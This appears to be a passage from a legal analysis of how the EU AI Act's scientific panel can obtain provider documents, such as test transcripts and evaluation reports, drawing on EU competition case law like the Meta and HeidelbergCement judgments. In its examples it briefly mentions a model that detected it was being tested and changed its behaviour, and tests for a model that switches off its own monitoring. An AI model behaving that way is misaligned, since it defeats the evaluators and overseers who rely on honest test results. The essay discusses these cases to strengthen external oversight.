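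The AI Office might answer that source code is outside the scope of an information request. Article 92 of the Act, on evaluations, expressly mentions source code, while Article 91 covers only documentation and information. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because the European Commission's July 2026 rules on proceedings against providers use the phrase "source code or any other information", which suggests that the Commission regards code as a kind of information.

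Supervised viewing would make this item easier to grant. The rapporteur could read a few hundred lines of scoring software on a Commission computer without taking a copy away. The panel's rules require "secure means" of access without specifying them. In cases that may lead to a fine, the July 2026 rules already allow the Commission to disclose some documents at its premises.

#### The model weights

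The weights are the hardest item on her list to justify. She would learn almost nothing about cyber risk by reading them. She would have to run the model, and she could do that for most tests without a copy. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), Anthropic's outside evaluators work through an application programming interface, with settings that prevent the storage of content. A copy of the weights would also be a serious security risk, because a thief could run the model without the provider's safeguards.

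Some research, such as training the model not to refuse and then measuring what it can do, requires deeper access. That research belongs in an evaluation by the European Commission under Article 92. A rapporteur who believes the published tests are inadequate should recommend an evaluation instead of requesting the weights as if they were a document.

#### The narrowed request

Her revised request would cover the cyber chapters of the report, about thirty transcripts and a supervised look at the scoring software. The AI Office still has to weigh the burden on the provider against the value of the information. The provider would need some staff time to draw the sample and redact it, and three people bound to confidentiality would see the results. The Office would get informed advice on whether a widely available model makes serious cyberattacks easier. It would be difficult to call that disproportionate,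 whereas the original list included the provider's most valuable assets, with no good reason given for two of them.

### Justifying a request for an unseen document

Critics can object that a test like this is impossible to meet, because the rapporteur must show that she can't work without a document, and that she is asking for no more detail than she needs, before she has read it. The objection is most serious when a provider has something to hide, because the less it publishes, the less the rapporteur can use to explain what is missing.

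Part of the answer is that she has to justify filling a gap in her knowledge, and she can describe that gap without having seen the document. In the example, she knows that the model failed 88% of the hardest tasks and that nobody outside the company knows why. Any record of the failed attempts would help explain why, and she knows such records should exist because the law and the Code specify much of what a provider must write down. This reply works well for evaluation results and incident reports, but much less well for records that no rule requires, such as those of a test the provider abandoned halfway.

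On the standard of proof, Article 15(3) requires the rapporteur to "substantiate" her points, which means giving good reasons and supporting facts. In competition law, the Commission need only have reasonably supposed that the information might help its investigation, and "certainty cannot be required", according to the General Court's *Meta Platforms Ireland v Commission* (2023). The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because that case concerned the Commission's own investigation of a suspected infringement, and because information that "may help" is easier to justify than information without which the task fails.

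A rapporteur can also request information in stages. She could first ask for a list of the cyber tests that the provider ran, with dates and a one-line description of each. The list would reveal little and take little effort to produce, and it might show that the provider ran six tests but published the results of only four. She could then ask for the other two by name. Every request needs authorisation from a third of the panel, so she would save time by asking members to approve both stages at once, with a clear limit on the second.

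The AI Office can make up for some of what the rapporteur doesn't know. It may have the Model Report, and it can ask the provider in a structured dialogue which records exist. But the Office could then reject her request based on a document she has never seen. If it thinks the document would not help her, it should at least describe the contents in general terms so that she can respond.

These replies defeat the objection only if the AI Office interprets "will prevent" reasonably. The Act allows the Commission to set conditions for panel requests, but a condition that no honest rapporteur could meet would make Article 91(3) pointless. The Office should accept a request that identifies a specific unanswered question, explains why other sources can't answer it and gives good reason to think the provider's records can. Even then, the panel will probably miss documents that nobody outside the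 company suspects exist, though a whistleblower or an inspection might reveal them.

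## How EU courts have judged comparable requests

There is no case law yet on Article 91 of the AI Act, which has applied only since August 2026. The closest precedents come from competition law, where the European Commission has demanded documents from companies for decades. Article 18 of Regulation 1/2003, the EU's procedural law for competition cases, lets the Commission demand "all necessary information". A binding demand must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline. Article 91(4) of the AI Act requires much the same of a request to a model provider.

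Companies can challenge the European Commission's information requests before the General Court, then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The leading disputes involve the Dutch electricity company SEP, the cement maker HeidelbergCement, the chipmaker Qualcomm and Meta. Of these, only HeidelbergCement has won, because the Commission did not explain clearly enough what it was investigating.

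### A clear purpose

The Commission suspected cement companies of restricting imports, sharing out markets and coordinating prices. In March 2011, more than two years after its first inspections, it sent HeidelbergCement a long questionnaire that described these suspicions only in general terms. The General Court upheld the request, but in March 2016 the Court of Justice annulled it because the Commission's reasons for it were too brief and vague.

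The General Court restated the reasoning in its 2023 judgment on Meta. Whether information is necessary depends on what the Commission wants it for, so a judge can't check necessity if the purpose is unclear. The Commission must identify the infringement it suspects, but it need not reveal its evidence or set out a precise legal analysis. How much it must explain depends on the stage of the investigation and on what it already knows. In the cement investigation, the Commission could have been more specific because it had already been collecting evidence for two years.

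Meta made a similar complaint about a request of 4 May 2020 concerning Facebook's use of data, calling the request a "fishing expedition" that would let the Commission audit its whole business. The General Court disagreed because the Commission had listed the practices it suspected. These practices included sharing data with other companies on restrictive conditions, using products such as the Onavo app to collect commercially valuable data on competing services, and denying competitors access to Facebook's data.

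Meta argued that the list gave only examples. The General Court treated it as exhaustive, since an open-ended list would have made the investigation too broad to be lawful. The ruling rejected Meta's argument but also limited what the Commission could investigate under that request.

### A link between the information and the purpose

In the SEP case, the Commission was examining dealings between SEP, through which Dutch electricity producers cooperated, and its gas supplier Gasunie. It asked to see SEP's contract to buy gas from another supplier, the Norwegian company Statoil. SEP replied that the contract was irrelevant to the investigation and confidential. It lost in 1991 before the General Court, then called the Court of First Instance, and again on appeal in 1994. It was enough that the Statoil contract could help the Commission understand SEP's dealings with Gasunie.

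The Qualcomm case shows how loose this link can be. The Commission suspected Qualcomm of selling chips below cost to drive out a competitor. In 2017, after sending the company formal charges, the Commission demanded more information. The Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that the Commission decides which information it needs. It may ask for more even when it has proof of an infringement, for example to find out how long the infringement lasted. A judge checks only whether the Commission could reasonably suppose, when it made the request, that the information might help, so the request remains lawful even if the documents later turn out to be useless.

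Meta's case tested this rule on a much larger scale. According to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *EU General Court rules on protection of private data in competition investigations* (2023), this was the first EU court ruling on a request based on digital search terms. The Commission had already sent Meta more than 100 questions in March 2019. It then asked for the internal documents containing certain words that three people had written or received over about seven years. If Meta did not comply, it faced a possible penalty of €8 million a day.

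Some of the search terms were everyday phrases, but the Commission had taken each of them from a Meta document it already knew.

| Search term | Where the Commission had found it | What it hoped to find |
|---|---|---|
| "big question" | An email ordering staff to deny certain operators access to Facebook's programming interfaces | Decisions to shut out competitors |
| "for free" | An email about ways to make money from data | Deals to share data on conditions |
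| "not good for us" | A 2012 email about developers who used Facebook's data and gave none back | Deals to share data on conditions |
| "shut* down" (the asterisk also catches words such as "shutting") | Published internal documents, and an email approving limits on the Vine app | Decisions to shut out competitors |

The General Court accepted all four terms. It also rejected Meta's complaint that other terms, such as combinations of "compet*" and "shar*", produced too many results. Any search returns some irrelevant documents, so many results do not prove that a term has no link to the suspected infringement. The Commission also did not have to justify each term separately in its decision.

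Meta wanted its own lawyers to remove the irrelevant documents before handing over the rest. The General Court refused, because the Commission could not have checked what the lawyers had left out. Meta could still ask the Commission to return irrelevant documents afterwards, and the Commission had to consider any request that gave reasons.

The judges reviewed the search terms one at a time, and only those that Meta had challenged in its original application, refusing to assess the list as a whole. If one term had been too vague, they would have annulled the request for that term and left the others in force. This makes it hard to defeat a long request, because the company has to find fault with each item.

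### The burden on the company

In SEP and in later cases, the General Court has required that the work of answering a request not be disproportionate to the needs of the inquiry. The rule sets no maximum number of hours or documents. A demand that would be excessive in a minor case can be acceptable in a complicated one. Qualcomm objected to the amount of work needed to answer the request it received, but neither the General Court nor the Court of Justice accepted that this made the request unlawful.

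Meta's argument about its workload failed because the company objected only to the effort of removing names from private documents, which the Commission had made optional. The judgment therefore gives little guidance on how much work would be too much.

The Commission can defend a large request by showing that it narrowed the request first. Before adopting its decision requesting documents from Meta, it withdrew an earlier version, asked Meta how many results each search term produced, and then cut both the search terms and the number of people whose files it wanted searched. The General Court treated these cuts as evidence that the Commission had weighed its needs against the rights of Meta and its staff. A company that negotiates may get a smaller request, but that request will be harder to challenge.

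### Private documents and the virtual data room

The search also returned documents about people's private lives. On the day it adopted the request, the Commission offered a separate procedure for sensitive documents unrelated to Meta's business. The two sides discussed how it might work, and Meta went to court in July 2020.

The President of the General Court first suspended the whole request. On 29 October 2020 he lifted the suspension except for documents that were unrelated to Meta's business and contained sensitive personal data. Meta did not have to supply these until the Commission had set up a *virtual data room*, a secure online space for reading documents. The President is often credited with the idea, but Alessi (2026) notes that he took it over from the Commission's own proposal. The Commission added the procedure to its request in December 2020. It works as follows:

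1. Meta identifies the protected documents and sends them separately. It may remove names and other identifying details, but the Commission can demand the full version if the investigation requires it.
2. The Commission places the documents in the data room. As few investigators as possible may enter, and an equal number of Meta's lawyers must be present, in person or online.
3. The investigators select the documents they consider relevant, and the lawyers can comment before any of these go into the case file.
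4. If the two sides still disagree, Meta can ask a director in the Commission's competition department to decide.

Meta argued that even a quick look by the investigators invaded people's privacy. The General Court held that the procedure gave enough protection. One weakness is that the director who settles disagreements works in the same department as the investigators, so the procedure gives the company no independent decision-maker.

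The data room also excludes documents that mix private and business matters. Meta gave eight examples that it thought deserved protection. One was an email in which an employee supported someone in a future election. The judges saw no business content in it, so Meta had not shown that the data room excluded it. They found that the other seven contained no data the law treats as sensitive, such as information about health, religion or political opinions. These seven included an email about the difficulties of raising teenagers and a job applicant's CV.

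### Meta's appeals

On the same day, the General Court also dismissed Meta's challenge to a parallel request about Facebook Marketplace, Meta's classified advertising service, in case T-452/20 (General Court of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court* (2023)). Meta appealed both judgments. Its grounds in the Marketplace case, summarised in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-496/23 P* (2024), include the refusal to assess the request as a whole and the lack of safeguards for mixed documents.

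The first of these is Meta's better argument. Twenty items can each be reasonable and still add up to an excessive burden, which a judge who looks at them one at a time may miss. But the rule on burden already allows a judge to consider the total work. Meta's difficulty was that it had complained about only a small part of that work.

The Court of Justice heard the appeals in November 2025. Meta told the judges that the Commission had been "draining an ocean to catch a fish" (Crofts, 2025, *Meta asks EU's top court to overturn ‘aberrant’ info demands*). The court's president, Koen Lenaerts, expressed doubts about how Meta was arguing its case. By then the dispute had lasted more than five years, and the Commission had fined Meta €797.7 million over Marketplace, according to PYMNTS.

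On 26 February 2026 Advocate General Athanasios Rantos advised the court to dismiss both appeals. According to the summary in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Rantos proposes the dismissal of the appeals by Meta* (2026), he thought that the Commission need not show the relevance of each document in advance, that numbers alone cannot determine whether a request is necessary and proportionate, and that the Commission could obtain mixed documents without a data room. The opinion does not bind the judges, and no judgment seems to have followed yet. If they side with Meta, they could tighten the test for broad requests.

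### From suspected infringements to scientific questions

In all these cases, the judges assessed the request against a suspected infringement. A rapporteur on the AI Act's scientific panel might not suspect one, so the natural substitute is the question her task requires her to answer. The test would then be whether the Commission could reasonably suppose, when it sent the request, that the information might help her answer that question.

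The word "necessary" in Article 91(3) does not rule out such a lenient test. Article 18 of the competition rules uses the same word, and the judges still ask only whether the information may help. But the Commission's own regulation on the panel sets a stricter condition, "will prevent", which stands in the way of that test. A request could therefore be lawful under the Act, as the courts would probably read it, and still fail under the panel's rules. If the AI Office approved such a request, the provider could object that the Commission had broken its own rules, which bind it until it changes them.

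#### Requests without a suspicion

Under competition law, the Commission can require companies to answer its questions without accusing them of anything. It sends questions to the competitors and customers of the company it is investigating, and it can open an inquiry into a whole sector when prices or trade patterns suggest that competition isn't working. These powers are a good reply to a provider who might argue that only a suspicion can justify making a company search its files.

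A sector inquiry is probably a better comparison for the panel's work than the Meta case, because it aims to find out what is going on in an industry. But it still serves the enforcement of competition law, whereas some of the panel's tasks, such as helping to design templates, have little to do with enforcement. No court has decided how much work a company must do for a purpose like that. The "needs of the inquiry" are easy to defend if the rapporteur is assessing whether a model could help someone attack a power grid. They are much weaker if she wants examples for a template, so a judge should accept only a smaller burden on the company in that case.

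#### Stating a scientific purpose

The HeidelbergCement ruling is likely to matter more for the panel than for competition investigators. A suspected infringement limits a request because it involves particular conduct by particular companies, while scientific curiosity has no such limits. If the panel's stated purpose were "to study the loss of control over AI models", it could justify asking for almost anything a provider has. A purpose such as "to find out whether the provider's tests would detect a model that switches off its own monitoring" would limit the request to certain tests and their results.

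If a court followed the Meta approach, it would strike out only the excessive item, so a rapporteur should list her items separately. A vague purpose, however, could invalidate the whole request, as it did in HeidelbergCement.

If she requests information in stages, her first request can probably be less precise than the later ones. A judge could expect her to explain in the later requests what she has already learned.

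#### Searching a provider's records

The rapporteur could use search terms, like those in the Meta case, to handle large sets of test transcripts. Suppose a provider has published one transcript in which a model detected that it was being tested and changed its behaviour. The rapporteur could ask the provider to search the rest for distinctive phrases from that transcript. Each phrase would come from a known example of the behaviour she was studying, which would give her the kind of link that the General Court accepted.

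She should choose the search terms herself, or at least check them. If she asked for "any relevant transcripts", the provider would decide what she needed to see, and the General Court rejected that arrangement when Meta proposed it. The comparison with Meta's case is limited because the same idea can be worded in many ways in a model's output. A search for exact phrases might miss most of the relevant transcripts, so a random sample would still be useful as a check.

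#### Whose judgement counts

In competition cases, the Commission decides what it needs, asks for it and reads the answer. Under Article 91(3), the rapporteur, the AI Office and the Commission share these roles. The courts have not had to decide whose reasonable belief matters when these roles are shared.

A court would most likely examine the Commission's belief, because the Commission adopts the measure that a provider would challenge. But the Commission would presumably defend that belief with the rapporteur's explanation. A judge who is not an AI expert would have little reason to overrule a technical explanation that both she and the AI Office found convincing. A badly reasoned request from the panel could therefore cause problems at the AI Office and later in court.

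#### Readers outside the Commission

The General Court dismissed Meta's fear of leaks partly because EU law binds Commission officials to professional secrecy, and Meta gave no reason to expect them to break it. The panel's members have also promised confidentiality, but most of them have other jobs, usually at universities. A provider could argue that the courts' trust in officials does not automatically extend to panel members.

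SEP similarly feared that Dutch officials would learn the terms of its contract with Statoil. The competition rules of the time required the Commission to pass documents to national authorities, and the Dutch state had a stake in Gasunie, a rival of Statoil. The Court of Justice upheld the Commission's demand for the contract but treated passing it on as a separate matter. If a company raises a serious objection of this kind, the Commission must consider the objection and give a reasoned decision that the company can challenge before the national authorities see the document.

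A provider might claim the same protection before its documents reach the panel. The argument would be strong if the Commission had overlooked a rapporteur's link to a competitor, but it is much weaker as a general objection. The Dutch state had a financial interest in a competing supplier, while the panel's independence rules are meant to exclude members with such interests. The AI Act also provides for requests whose purpose is to inform the panel, so a provider can't treat the panel's access as an unexpected side effect.

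#### What the data room could do for the panel

A virtual data room would suit some of the material a rapporteur might request. Reports of serious incidents, for example, could include users' conversations with a chatbot about their health or political views. The rapporteur could examine these reports in the data room and keep only the passages that explain what went wrong, preferably without names.

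The data room used in the Meta case would be less useful for trade secrets. It helped investigators discard private documents that were unlikely to be relevant, but a rapporteur who asks for a secret test method wants it because it is relevant, so filtering out irrelevant documents would not protect it. The provider's lawyers could also work out what she suspected by watching which documents she opened. The Commission's July 2026 rules on model evaluations address a similar problem by allowing the Commission to make providers switch off logging. If the AI Office adopts the data room for the panel, it should let the lawyers comment on the documents the rapporteur selects but not watch her read.

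## Who decides, and what the panel can do after a refusal

The AI Office assesses each request from the panel under Article 16 of Regulation 2025/454, the European Commission's rules for the panel. If it finds the request necessary and proportionate, it may prepare a decision, and the Commission may then send the provider a request for information. If it does not, it must tell the panel why, and the rules provide no appeal.

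### The two-week assessment

The Office has two weeks to decide after it receives a complete request. At any time before it decides, it can ask the rapporteur for more information to substantiate the request, which then counts as incomplete until she answers. Article 16 does not limit how many times the Office can do this. Suppose the rapporteur requests thirty test transcripts on 1 March, and on 12 March the Office asks why ten would not be enough. If she replies on 22 March, the Office has until 5 April to decide, five weeks after her original request.

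Only questions to the rapporteur extend the deadline. If the Office wants to ask the provider how much work the request would involve, it has to do so within the same two weeks. Two weeks is short for a dispute over trade secrets, so the Office may be tempted to ask the rapporteur a question just to gain time. She can make this harder by answering the obvious questions in the request.

The deadline covers only the Office's decision, not the time the Commission then takes to issue the request or the time the provider gets to answer. Article 16 also sets no consequence for a missed deadline. If the Office stays silent, the panel has neither an approval nor a refusal with reasons it could respond to.

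The Office must send its reasons for a refusal to the whole panel, not only to the rapporteur. Good reasons would identify the item that failed and the condition it did not meet. If the Office wrote only that the request raised trade secret concerns, the rapporteur could not tell whether to ask for less or to explain more.

### Discretion to refuse a request that passes the test

The European Commission does not have to act on a panel request that passes the test. Under Article 91(3) of the Act, in the Commission's current text, the Commission "may issue" a request for information if the conditions are met, and under Article 16(2) of the panel's rules, the Office "may prepare" the decision.

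"May" probably lets the Commission decline to request the information even after it has found that the rapporteur needs it and that the burden is justified. One could also read the word as giving the Commission a power it ought to use once it has made those findings. But the panel's rules use "shall" for the appointment of a rapporteur to help a national authority, which suggests that the drafters would have used it for the panel's own requests if they had meant to create an obligation.

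The Commission may have good reasons not to request the documents. It might be preparing to investigate the same provider and not want to reveal its interest, or the provider might have offered the documents voluntarily. But the Office is expressly required to give reasons only when a request fails the test. The panel could cite Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which places a general duty on the administration to give reasons for its decisions. However, that article protects people who deal with the administration, and it is doubtful whether it helps a body that advises the Commission from within.

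| Why the panel does not get the information | Must the Office give the panel reasons? | Does the AI Board hear about it? |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission appoints no rapporteur, so nobody can make a request | No | No |
| The request fails the test | Yes | Yes |
| The request passes, but the Office prepares no decision | Not expressly | Yes, because the Office reports on all requests it receives |
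| The Office prepares a decision, but the Commission does not issue the request | Not expressly | It hears of the request, but perhaps not of the outcome |
| The provider answers, but the Office refuses access on security grounds | Not expressly | Probably |

The Commission could close most of these gaps by explaining every negative outcome to the panel, which it can do without changing any rule.

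### The division between the AI Office and the Commission

The AI Office assesses the panel's request and prepares the decision, and the Commission issues the request to the provider. A provider would therefore take the Commission to court. The panel does not get a second opinion, because the Office is part of the Commission.

The panel's rules do not specify who signs for the Commission. The commissioners can authorise a commissioner or a senior official to adopt routine measures in the Commission's name. The second step will be mostly a formality if an official close to the Office signs. But if a commissioner signs, trade policy could affect the decision on a request to a large American company, even though it has no bearing on whether the rapporteur needs the documents.

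### The AI Office's other roles

The Office judges the panel's requests, shares the secretariat with the Joint Research Centre, and commissions the paid work. It may also dismiss an expert who breaches the independence rules. The Commission chooses the rapporteurs and will decide whose terms to renew when the current ones end in 2028.

The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) allows the Commission to dismiss members who are "no longer capable of contributing effectively to the group's deliberations", a ground that the regulation does not contain. A call for applications cannot widen a regulation, but a member in dispute with the Office might not want to rely on that.

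The Office still can't dictate the panel's advice. Under Article 68(4) of the Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), members may "neither seek nor take instructions from anyone". The Office and the panel also usually want the same thing, since both need facts from providers.

The interests of the panel and the Office diverge when the panel's advice might embarrass the Office. Suppose the Office accepted a provider's safety report, and a rapporteur later asks for the test transcripts behind it. If the transcripts show that the report was wrong, they also show that the Office missed the error. The officials who might have to admit this would decide whether the rapporteur can see the transcripts.

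The Office openly obstructing requests is probably a smaller danger than experts being too cautious in making them. A rapporteur who works closely with the Office and hopes for further tasks may leave out an item she expects it to dislike. The Office then has no refusal to report to the Board. There is no public evidence that this has happened, though it would leave very little evidence if it had.

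#### Checks on the Office

The Office must report regularly to the AI Board on the requests it receives and the decisions it takes. The Board cannot overturn a refusal, but member states can ask why the Office has refused so many requests. The public may also learn something from the minutes of the Board's meetings, which the European Commission publishes. Minutes from spring 2025 record that several members called for more consultation of member states. Minutes that detailed could show how many requests the panel had made and how many had failed, though probably not much about the reasons.

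The regulation's list of what the Secretariat must publish leaves out requests and refusals. The call for experts provided for wider publication, with exceptions only on the grounds in Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's law on public access to documents. A journalist could apply for a refusal letter under that law and challenge the Commission in court if it withheld the letter. The law's exceptions include commercial interests and investigations, and the Commission would probably rely on both.

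Members of the European Parliament can also question the Commission about its enforcement. For example, Piotr Müller asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce the rules on advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, replied that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*).

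An Office of that size could easily separate the staff who help a rapporteur from those who assess her request, though the regulation does not require it. The Office could also have the Joint Research Centre support the rapporteur. The Centre does not enforce the Act and has less reason to worry about what a request might reveal.

### What changed after the 2024 consultation

The Commission consulted the public on a draft of the panel's rules from 18 October to 15 November 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on European Commission draft implementing regulation*. Under that draft, the AI Office already had the power to grant or refuse requests. Neither the ICCL nor the Future of Life Institute asked the Commission to give the panel this power. Such a change would have achieved little, because the Act itself lets only the Commission send requests to providers. The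 ICCL focused on how the Office would use its power.

| Subject | Draft of October 2024 | What the ICCL asked for | Final text of March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for deciding on a request | No deadline | A maximum period | Two weeks from a complete request |
| Openness about decisions on requests | No publication | Timely publication of decisions and reasons | Reasons to the panel and reports to the Board, but no publication |
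| Trade secrets | Part of the rules on requests | Deletion of the references | Still part of the rules on requests |
| Experts' interests in providers | No "financial or other interests" | A conflict of interest makes an expert ineligible | No job or contract with a provider that could affect independence, and a duty to declare other interests |

The deadline was the ICCL's clearest success, although it is weaker because the Office can restart it. The ICCL also argued that the Commission should rely on panel members' existing duty of professional secrecy and give them the information they need, but the Commission kept the references to trade secrets.

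The final regulation is looser than the draft on conflicts of interest. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers see EU Commission finalize panel of scientific experts*, reported significant changes on this subject. One was that the draft, as quoted by the ICCL, expressly barred experts from having financial interests in a provider, while the final regulation still requires independence but no longer expressly bans, for example, owning shares. Applicants for the panel had to declare their investments and any support that they or their research institution had received from companies in the field over the previous five years.

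Research funding is a concern for a panel made up mostly of academics. The ICCL warned in September 2024 that AI companies were investing heavily in academia to influence regulators indirectly. With fewer automatic exclusions, somebody has to check each rapporteur's interests before she reads a provider's test results, and panel members are badly placed to check their colleagues. The ICCL wanted the panel to have more information, but its warning is also one of the better arguments for leaving the decision with the Commission.

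The Future of Life Institute also wanted the Secretariat to publish each rapporteur's responsibilities. The final text does not require this, so outsiders cannot tell which tasks have a rapporteur and could lead to a request. Other respondents focused more on who would sit on the panel. The ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee's *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2024) recommended seeking expertise beyond the technical, for example in ethics and law, and ACT | The App Association's *Feedback of ACT* (2024) asked for experts who understand small companies.

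### Options after a refusal

#### A narrower request

The rapporteur can try again. The regulation sets no waiting period and no limit on the number of requests. She can send the same list with better reasons if the Office found her explanation insufficient, or shorten the list if the Office found it too long.

Shortening the list can make her advice less reliable. In the earlier example of the hacking tests, cutting the sample from thirty transcripts to ten would lower her chance of seeing a refusal from 96% to 65%. She might accept ten to get a quick answer, but she should then report that finding no refusals in so small a sample proves little.

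A revised request probably needs new authorisation from 20 members, because the first authorisation covered a different request. The members could avoid a second vote by approving a fallback version at the start.

#### A qualified alert

If the rapporteur already has evidence of danger, such as results from members' own tests of the released model, she can propose an alert, which needs 31 votes instead of 20.

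An alert is a poor substitute for a request in most other cases. It has to concern a particular model, so it does not help a rapporteur who is designing a benchmark. The panel also needs a reason to suspect a risk before it issues an alert, and a refused request does not provide that reason. If members issued alerts mainly to get documents, the Office would soon take their alerts less seriously.

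#### Published advice that states the gap

The rapporteur can finish her task without the documents and explain in her advice what she could not establish. Under Article 12 of the panel's rules, the Secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations without undue delay, unless this would disclose confidential business information, trade secrets or "strategic interests of the Union". Stating that the panel asked for test transcripts and did not receive them would normally disclose none of these.

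The final regulation does not require the AI Office to review these opinions first, a point the AAE raised in the consultation. But the Office helps to run the Secretariat, which controls the website and applies the exceptions. The last exception could cause trouble because the regulation does not define the Union's strategic interests. The Office would be wise to publish criticism of its own refusals quickly, because a delay would look worse than the criticism.

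This option works best if the rapporteur explains how the missing evidence could change her conclusion. She could write, for example, that her view of the model depends on how many of its failed tests were refusals. The Office and the provider would then know which fact is needed, and the provider might prefer to release the transcripts voluntarily.

Speaking to the press is riskier for her. Members must not disclose confidential information they acquire through their panel work, and the regulation does not specify whether a refusal is confidential.

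#### Questions for the Commission's own requests

Members can also suggest questions for the Commission to ask a provider under its ordinary power to check compliance, as they did in autumn 2026. They don't need a vote or have to prove that the panel needs the answers, but they have no right to see them. This matters more to a rapporteur who has to write advice than to a member who mainly wants the Office to act on a problem.

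### Whether the panel could go to court

The panel almost certainly cannot sue over a refusal. Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which governs challenges to EU measures, lists the institutions and bodies that can bring a case, and the panel is not among them. Other applicants must be natural or legal persons, and Regulation 2025/454 does not give the panel legal personality. The regulation also provides no money for lawyers, only for fees and travel.

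The panel's best precedent is a 1990 case in which the Court of Justice let the European Parliament sue to protect its own powers, although the treaty did not then give it that right. A panel that never received the information it needed could claim that the Commission had made its power under Article 91(3) meaningless. But the Parliament is one of the institutions that the treaties set up to balance one another, while the panel is an advisory body that the Commission created by regulation, as the legislators had instructed, so a court would probably regard the refusal as an internal matter.

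A rapporteur who sued in her own name would have a slightly better case. As a natural person, she would only have to show that the refusal concerned her directly and individually. She could compare herself to a company that complains to the Commission about a competitor, which can challenge the rejection of its complaint. The comparison is weak because the company is defending its own interests, whereas the rapporteur wants the information for a public task. The Commission's discretion under Article 91(3) also counts against her, because EU courts have long refused to let individuals challenge the Commission's discretionary choice not to take a member state to court. She would have a much better case if the Commission dismissed her from the panel, since that would change her own legal position.

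A member state has the best chance of getting a case heard. It does not need to show that the refusal affects it, and it could learn of the refusal through the AI Board. Its strongest complaint would be that the Office never answered the panel's request, because the regulation obliges the Office to process requests within two weeks. A reasoned refusal would be much harder to challenge. Even if the member state won, the court could not itself send the request to the provider, and the Commission could refuse again with better reasons. Meta's challenge to the Commission's request for documents took almost three years in the General Court alone. After a similar delay, a rapporteur's question about a particular AI model would probably be out of date.

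The European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU bodies, is a more realistic option. Any EU citizen or resident can complain, which includes most panel members. The Ombudsman can criticise a late or unexplained decision and recommend a remedy, but cannot force the Commission to issue a request.

### The case for Commission control

Legal responsibility is the strongest argument for leaving the decision with the Commission. A demand for information can lead to a fine, so the provider needs someone to sue if the demand is unlawful. It can sue the Commission, which also answers to the Parliament, while the panel's sixty part-time experts are not accountable in that way. This also protects the experts, because a provider that objects to a request has to dispute it with the Commission's lawyers rather than with an individual expert.

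The Commission can also treat providers consistently. Rapporteurs will disagree about how much evidence they need, and two of them might ask the same company for overlapping records in the same month. The Office can see both requests, along with its own, and combine them.

EU law limits how far an institution can delegate its powers. In the Meroni case of 1958, the Court of Justice ruled that the High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, could not delegate wide discretion to private bodies managing a scrap metal scheme. Weighing a company's secrets against the value of scientific advice also involves a good deal of discretion. In 2014, however, the Court allowed the EU's financial markets authority to restrict short selling, because legislation set precise conditions and courts could review the decisions. The EU legislators could perhaps give the panel a narrow power on similar terms,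 such as access to documents that providers must already keep. But the panel has no staff or legal personality of its own, whereas the markets authority is a permanent agency with both.

The need for secrecy also supports this arrangement. If a panel member leaked a training method, the provider would probably seek damages from the EU, so it makes sense for an EU institution to decide how much of that risk to accept. The panel's purpose is another reason. The European Commission's *Recital 151* says the legislators set up the panel to support enforcement, and "in particular the monitoring activities of the AI Office". A supporting body does not usually have powers it can use against the wishes of the body it supports.

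### The case for a stronger panel

Critics can reply that independent advice is of little use if the body receiving it controls the evidence. The legislators could have asked the Office's own staff to assess systemic risks. They added outside experts, presumably because officials can miss things, get used to a provider's explanations or avoid a fight with a powerful company. The panel is most useful in these cases, which are also the ones where the Office has the most reason to refuse its requests.

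The panel may also be the better judge of what a task requires. The Commission recruited the panel's members for expertise in subjects such as deception by models, the ability of models to copy themselves and the verification of claims about computing power. The Office has capable technical staff, but according to Virkkunen their backgrounds are particularly in cybersecurity. An official with that background can judge a request for hacking tests well, but may be less sure why a rapporteur who studies deception wants the early versions of a test that the provider later changed.

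Delay strengthens the critics' case. The rapporteur must first be appointed and win 20 votes for the request, then wait for the Office, the Commission and the provider. Developers can release a new model in that time. Requiring 20 votes already filters out careless requests, so the Office's assessment also repeats some of the work.

These arguments show that the Commission has more discretion than it needs, but not that the panel should send demands to companies itself. The panel has no staff to handle the replies and no means of defending a demand in court. Legal responsibility and secrecy give the Commission good reason to check that a request is lawful and that the rapporteur can handle the material safely. If a request passes both checks, those concerns are poor reasons for the Commission to drop it without explanation.

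The Commission could fix this by amending Article 16(2) of its own regulation to oblige the Office to prepare a decision whenever a request passes the test, except for specific reasons such as a parallel investigation. The Commission would still issue every request and defend it in court. The Office could also accept the rapporteur's judgement of what she needs for her task unless it was clearly unreasonable, and concentrate on the developer's burden and secrets, which it understands better than she does.

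## What the developer must answer and how it can object

If the Commission acts on a panel request, it must write to the provider with the legal basis and purpose of the request, the information required, the deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers (Article 91(4) of the AI Act). These fines can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider can object on several grounds, but it usually has to hand over the information even if it is confidential.

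### The letter and the deadline

The legal basis of a panel request is Article 91(3), so the provider can tell that the panel wants the information and that people outside the Commission will read it. In the earlier hacking example, the request might cover the cyber chapters of the evaluation report and a random sample of thirty test transcripts.

The Act sets no minimum time for answering. Under Regulation 2026/1755, the European Commission's July 2026 rules on proceedings against providers, the Commission must consider all the interests concerned when it sets a deadline. The provider can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline passes. It must reply digitally, with a qualified electronic signature. The reply counts as received on the day the Commission acknowledges it. An unreadable or infected file does not count, although the provider gets a chance to fix it. Both rules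 make it risky to leave a large upload, such as thousands of transcripts, until the last day.

If the AI Office holds a structured dialogue before sending the letter, the provider can use it to suggest a less burdensome way to answer. But the provider has no right to a dialogue, so it can't count on one to narrow the request.

A dialogue also tells the provider in advance what the Office wants. In the separate regime for certain AI systems, the Office can order a company to keep its data and documents, but Article 91 gives it no such power. If the Office fears a provider might delete records, it would do better to send the request without a dialogue.

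### Who answers for the company

The provider or its representative must supply the information. A company must do this through the people authorised to represent it by law or by the company's statutes. An engineer may well write the answer, but one of those people has to submit it.

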